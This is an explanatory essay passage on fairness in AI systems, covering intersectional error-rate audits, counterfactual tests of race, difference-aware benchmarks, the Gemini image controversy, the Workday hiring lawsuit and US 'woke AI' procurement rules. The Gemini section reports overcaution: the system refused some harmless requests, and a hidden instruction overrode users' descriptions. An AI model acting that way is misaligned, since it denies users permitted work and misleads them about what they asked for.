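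Checking a system's error rate for every combination of demographic traits requires a large sample. Two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 80 groups. A sample of 4,000 people would contain 50 per group on average, and far fewer in the rarest. If a system makes two mistakes on 20 people, the observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 32%. With 200 mistakes on 2,000 people, the range narrows to between about 9% and 11%. Testing 80 groups would also produce about four false alarms at the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if the system treated every group alike.

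Staticians can estimate a small group's error rate by borrowing information from larger groups, but this can miss the unusually high error rate an auditor is looking for. Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women, and 6 points higher for darker-skinned men, than for lighter-skinned men. Adding these differences predicts an error rate of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, little more than a third of the true figure. When a group's error rate matters, an auditor usually has to recruit more of its members to test.

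### Can anyone change only a person's race?

Another way to define fairness is to ask whether the decision would have been the same if the person had been of another race or sex. Paired tests check this in a model by changing a name or a pronoun. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that the question is confused because it treats sex as a separate ingredient of a person that causes other things, such as career choice.

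Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex, as a social category, consists partly of social facts, such as who is expected to look after children. Similarly, owning a property and renting it out is what being a landlord consists of, rather than a cause of it, so it makes no sense to ask what a landlord would be like without the property. If they are right, nobody can change a person's sex and hold everything else fixed, because some of the rest is part of what it means to be a woman or a man in that society.

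It can be hard to change only an applicant's race on a résumé. Derek Mobley, whose lawsuit against Workday is described below, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, on his. A tester who replaced his name with a typically white one would create a white-sounding Morehouse graduate, who is a much rarer applicant. The tester could also change the college, but the replacement would have to be equivalent in every way except race, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

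In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues criticise datasets that have a single column for race, since a person's self-description, appearance and ancestry can point to different categories. They also object to treating racial groups as interchangeable values of a variable, because racial categories developed as part of a hierarchy.

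Defenders of paired tests can reply that they claim only to change a signal of race, not anyone's race, and to see whether the decision changes. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow recommend treating race as a collection of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can vary separately. On this view, a tester could change Mobley's name in one experiment and his college in another, and report both results.

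Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that a tester still needs a theory of race to know which elements belong in the bundle and to explain why the unequal treatment is wrong. An employer who rejects every Greg because of an old quarrel with a Greg would fail a test that swaps names, but he isn't discriminating against men.

That objection is a good reason not to define discrimination by a paired test, but not a reason to ignore the test's result. If a tool rejects Mobley's application under his own name and accepts it under another, he has a serious complaint whatever race turns out to be. The objection is stronger when a test that swaps names shows no difference, since Mobley's college could still reveal his race. Comparing error rates between groups avoids switching attributes but still requires deciding who belongs to which group.

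### When ignoring differences is unfair

Many tests of language models assume that a fair model gives the same answer whichever group a question mentions. Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. A doctor who asks about screening for cervical cancer needs an answer that distinguishes patients who have a cervix from those who don't. Someone who asks which groups a country's laws treat differently needs to hear about those differences.

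The researchers wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all, and tested ten models on them. Some questions were about facts and others about values. The researchers kept the two kinds apart because agreeing on a fact doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. In each set, some questions called for different answers for different groups, and others did not.

They then measured how often a model distinguished between groups when it should have, and how often it was right when it did. Both measures are necessary. Given 100 questions where it should distinguish and 100 where it shouldn't, a model that always distinguished would score 100% on the first measure but only 50% on the second, and one that never distinguished would score zero on the first.

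Models that did well on standard fairness tests often did poorly on these questions, and instructions to avoid bias could make the models do worse. A model can therefore score well on a fairness test by ignoring differences between groups, including those that matter to the person asking.

Noticing a difference between groups helps only if the difference is real and relevant. For years, American laboratories used a formula that adjusted estimates of kidney function for Black patients, which could make their kidneys look healthier than they were and delay a transplant. In 2021 a national task force recommended a formula without race. A chatbot that had learned the old formula would have harmed people by adjusting for race.

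Google's Gemini was the most public example of the opposite mistake. In February 2024, some users who asked it for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got images of Black and Asian people in uniform. It also drew racially varied Vikings, popes and American Founding Fathers. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and it restored the feature for some users that August. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

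A model that has learned from photographs in which most doctors are white men may draw a white man almost every time a user asks for "a doctor", though most of the world's doctors are not white men. Google's aim of avoiding this was reasonable, but it applied something like equal selection rates without checking what the user had asked for. "A doctor" could be almost anyone, while "a German soldier in 1943" belonged to an army that was overwhelmingly white.

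Accuracy alone doesn't determine how Gemini should draw 100 doctors. It could match the demographics of doctors in the user's country or worldwide, or show equal numbers of men and women. All three are defensible, and a user who wants one of them can say so. A hidden instruction that overrides a user's description is harder to defend.

### The Workday case

American employment law contains two ideas that resemble the ones above. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race, and it usually requires intent. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The company at the start of this section, with rates of 20% and 30%, has a ratio of two-thirds,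 which is below that threshold. But the law doesn't require equal selection rates, and an employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that every employer rejected him. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim go ahead.

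In June 2026 she ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that she also allowed a claim to proceed that the software uses gaps in employment as an indirect sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that its technology considers only qualifications.

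In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. Workday also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened them.

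Workday argues that each employer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject, so a court would have to judge the matter job by job. The argument has a sound statistical basis, because combined acceptance rates can differ by race even when each job accepts all races at the same rate. Suppose one job accepts 10% of applicants and another accepts 50%, regardless of race. If 900 of 1,000 Black applicants apply to the first job and 100 to the second, 140 (14%) are accepted. If 1,000 white applicants split evenly between the two jobs, 300 (30%) are accepted.

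Combining results across jobs can also hide discrimination, since a tool that favours Black applicants for one job and white applicants for another may look balanced overall. Sellers mentions Stanford research that found a hiring tool could pass an audit of its overall results while systematically screening out Black applicants. The plaintiffs so need comparisons within jobs, and if the same feature produces the same gap in many jobs, Workday's argument for treating each job separately becomes much weaker.

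The company also argues, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications lead to rejection or silence. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Even if a discriminatory tool lowered one group's chances by a quarter, most of its members would still report the same outcome as before. It would be more useful to compare the rates of these outcomes with the feature on and off.

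Nobody has yet made that comparison for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it. These are one side's arguments, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminated. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The American government has turned against disparate impact, the legal theory on which the case depends. In April 2025 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still use the theory.

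### The order against "woke AI"

Three months later, Trump signed an order on AI itself, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order does not regulate what companies sell to other customers.

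One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, as Gemini did. Critics with very different politics can agree about such pictures. Angelina Wang and her colleagues also object to models that suppress true differences between groups.

The order's definition of DEI is harder to apply. It includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on either ground, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and intersectionality. If an official asked a chatbot how accurate face-analysis software has been, a truthful answer might include an intersectional finding, the error rates for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. The order presumably permits this, because reporting a measurement doesn't manipulate anything, but a cautious company might leave it out. The order also lets developers build in ideological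 judgements if users can readily find out about them, for example from a published system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Google could perhaps have complied by disclosing its tuning, but that wouldn't have made the pictures more accurate.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memo from the White House budget director, told agencies how to carry out the order. It repeated the neutrality principle but softened the wording by leaving out "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask sellers for a way to report biased answers and for documents such as a model's usage policy. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, including paired prompts on political subjects. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.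 Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, went further in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design models that are accurate and objective. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend their use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

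Other agencies have kept closer to the original. The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon issued a memo that called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the narrower clause and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but said people could understand "ideological content" in very different ways. An official who asks a model for 100 doctors and gets 50 women could call the result biased, ideological or fair, and the clause doesn't define these terms well enough for the seller to know which applies.
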